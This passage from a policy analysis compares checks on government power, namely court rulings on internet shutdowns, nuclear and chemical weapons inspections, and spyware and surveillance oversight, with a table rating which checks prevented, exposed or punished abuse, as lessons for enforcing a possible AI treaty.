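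All four rulings came after service had returned, too late to help anyone during the shutdowns. They may have discouraged some later shutdowns, but there would be no record of the ones that never happened. The Togo ruling also depended on the absence of a national law allowing the shutdown, which a government can fix by passing one.

Bangladesh's government cut off the internet in July 2024 during protests that soon overthrew it. In December 2025, the interim government approved an ordinance banning internet shutdowns outright. A flat ban leaves officials less room for interpretation than a proportionality test. But an ordinance in Bangladesh lapses unless parliament adopts it, so the ban's future depended on the politicians elected in February 2026, who might one day face protests themselves and want the power to shut down the internet.

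### What weapons inspectors may look at

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the inspection of nuclear and chemical facilities. Both kinds of inspection have worked for decades without becoming tools of domestic repression, largely because the inspectors' powers are narrow.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares its material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor between visits. They must protect commercial secrets, and they have no reason to look at anyone's correspondence.

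Because their mandate was so narrow, inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha before the 1991 Gulf War missed a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. An additional agreement, introduced in 1997 and voluntary for each country, gives inspectors wider access. They can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice, and take samples elsewhere that may reveal undeclared work. A real failure can therefore create pressure to widen an inspection mandate, as might happen if someone trained a prohibited AI model at home.

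The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared chemical plants. Its inspectors can set their equipment to show only whether a sample matches a database of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they don't learn a company's other formulas. Member states approve the database. JingWang, the police app in Urumqi, also searched for matches with a list, but the police could change that list in secret.

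The treaty also allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. No country used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A right to inspect suspicious sites may therefore deter less cheating than it seems to.

An AI treaty could copy much of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system for data centres, which are large and few enough to declare, but not for personal devices. The agency carries out roughly 3,000 inspections a year, and at that rate, checking a million laptops once each would take more than 300 years. A government would have to automate the checks or leave them to its own police, and foreign inspectors would see little of what the software or the police were doing.

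Weapons inspectors also have no mandate to look for a government's abuse of its own citizens. Krier found the same gap in Plan A's checks.

### Features of the checks that worked

The table gives a rough verdict on each check. "Prevented" includes cases where abuse fell afterwards.

| Check | Prevented | Exposed | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek watchdogs and courts | No | Yes | Sellers only, under appeal |
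| European Parliament inquiry | No | Yes | No |
| Polish inquiries after 2023 | No | Yes | No convictions yet |
| US executive order on spyware | Delayed one contract | No | No |
| Section 702 court and Congress | Partly | Yes | No |
| WhatsApp's suit | Partly, if the injunction survives | Yes | Damages, under appeal |
| Indian Supreme Court | Little sign of it | No | No |
| ECOWAS court | No sign of it | No | Small damages |

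The table covers only eight cases, chosen because they are well documented. Most involve a scandal, so prevention had already failed. The table probably understates how often oversight works, because a judge who quietly refuses an improper request rarely makes the news. It also can't show which feature of a successful check stopped the abuse, because several usually occurred together.

Outsiders found most of the spyware. Forensic researchers first found it in the Greek and Polish cases, and WhatsApp detected NSO's attack on its own service. Justice Department lawyers, who worked within the government but outside the FBI, found many of the bureau's improper Section 702 searches by auditing its records. Device controls would need auditors with the same access and independence, because researchers would have no break-in to detect.

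Control over appointments mattered in Greece and the United States, where the government could change who sat on a watchdog that had criticised it. Greece's requirement for a three-fifths majority to appoint members should have protected ADAE, but it could do so only if a court enforced it in time. Control by k of n key-holders would have the same weakness if one government could replace enough of them.

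WhatsApp had a right to sue, so it could act without waiting for a prosecutor. The Greek victims could also take part in the trial and bring their own claims, although the three-month deadline weakened one of the charges. Victims can use such a right only if they learn what happened, so EYP's refusal to explain its actions to Androulakis is very damaging.

Narrow limits in statute have a better record than promises or executive orders. Singapore's law listed the offences for which police could use TraceTogether data, and no political use of the data has come to light. India required internet shutdowns to be proportionate but left that judgment to the officials who ordered them. A law on AI enforcement could list the exact programs that a device may refuse to run, though the government would often have to ask for updates to the list.

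Expiry dates worked for Section 702, a US surveillance law, because the FBI had to persuade Congress to renew its powers. They did little in India, where the officials who ordered an internet shutdown could renew it themselves.
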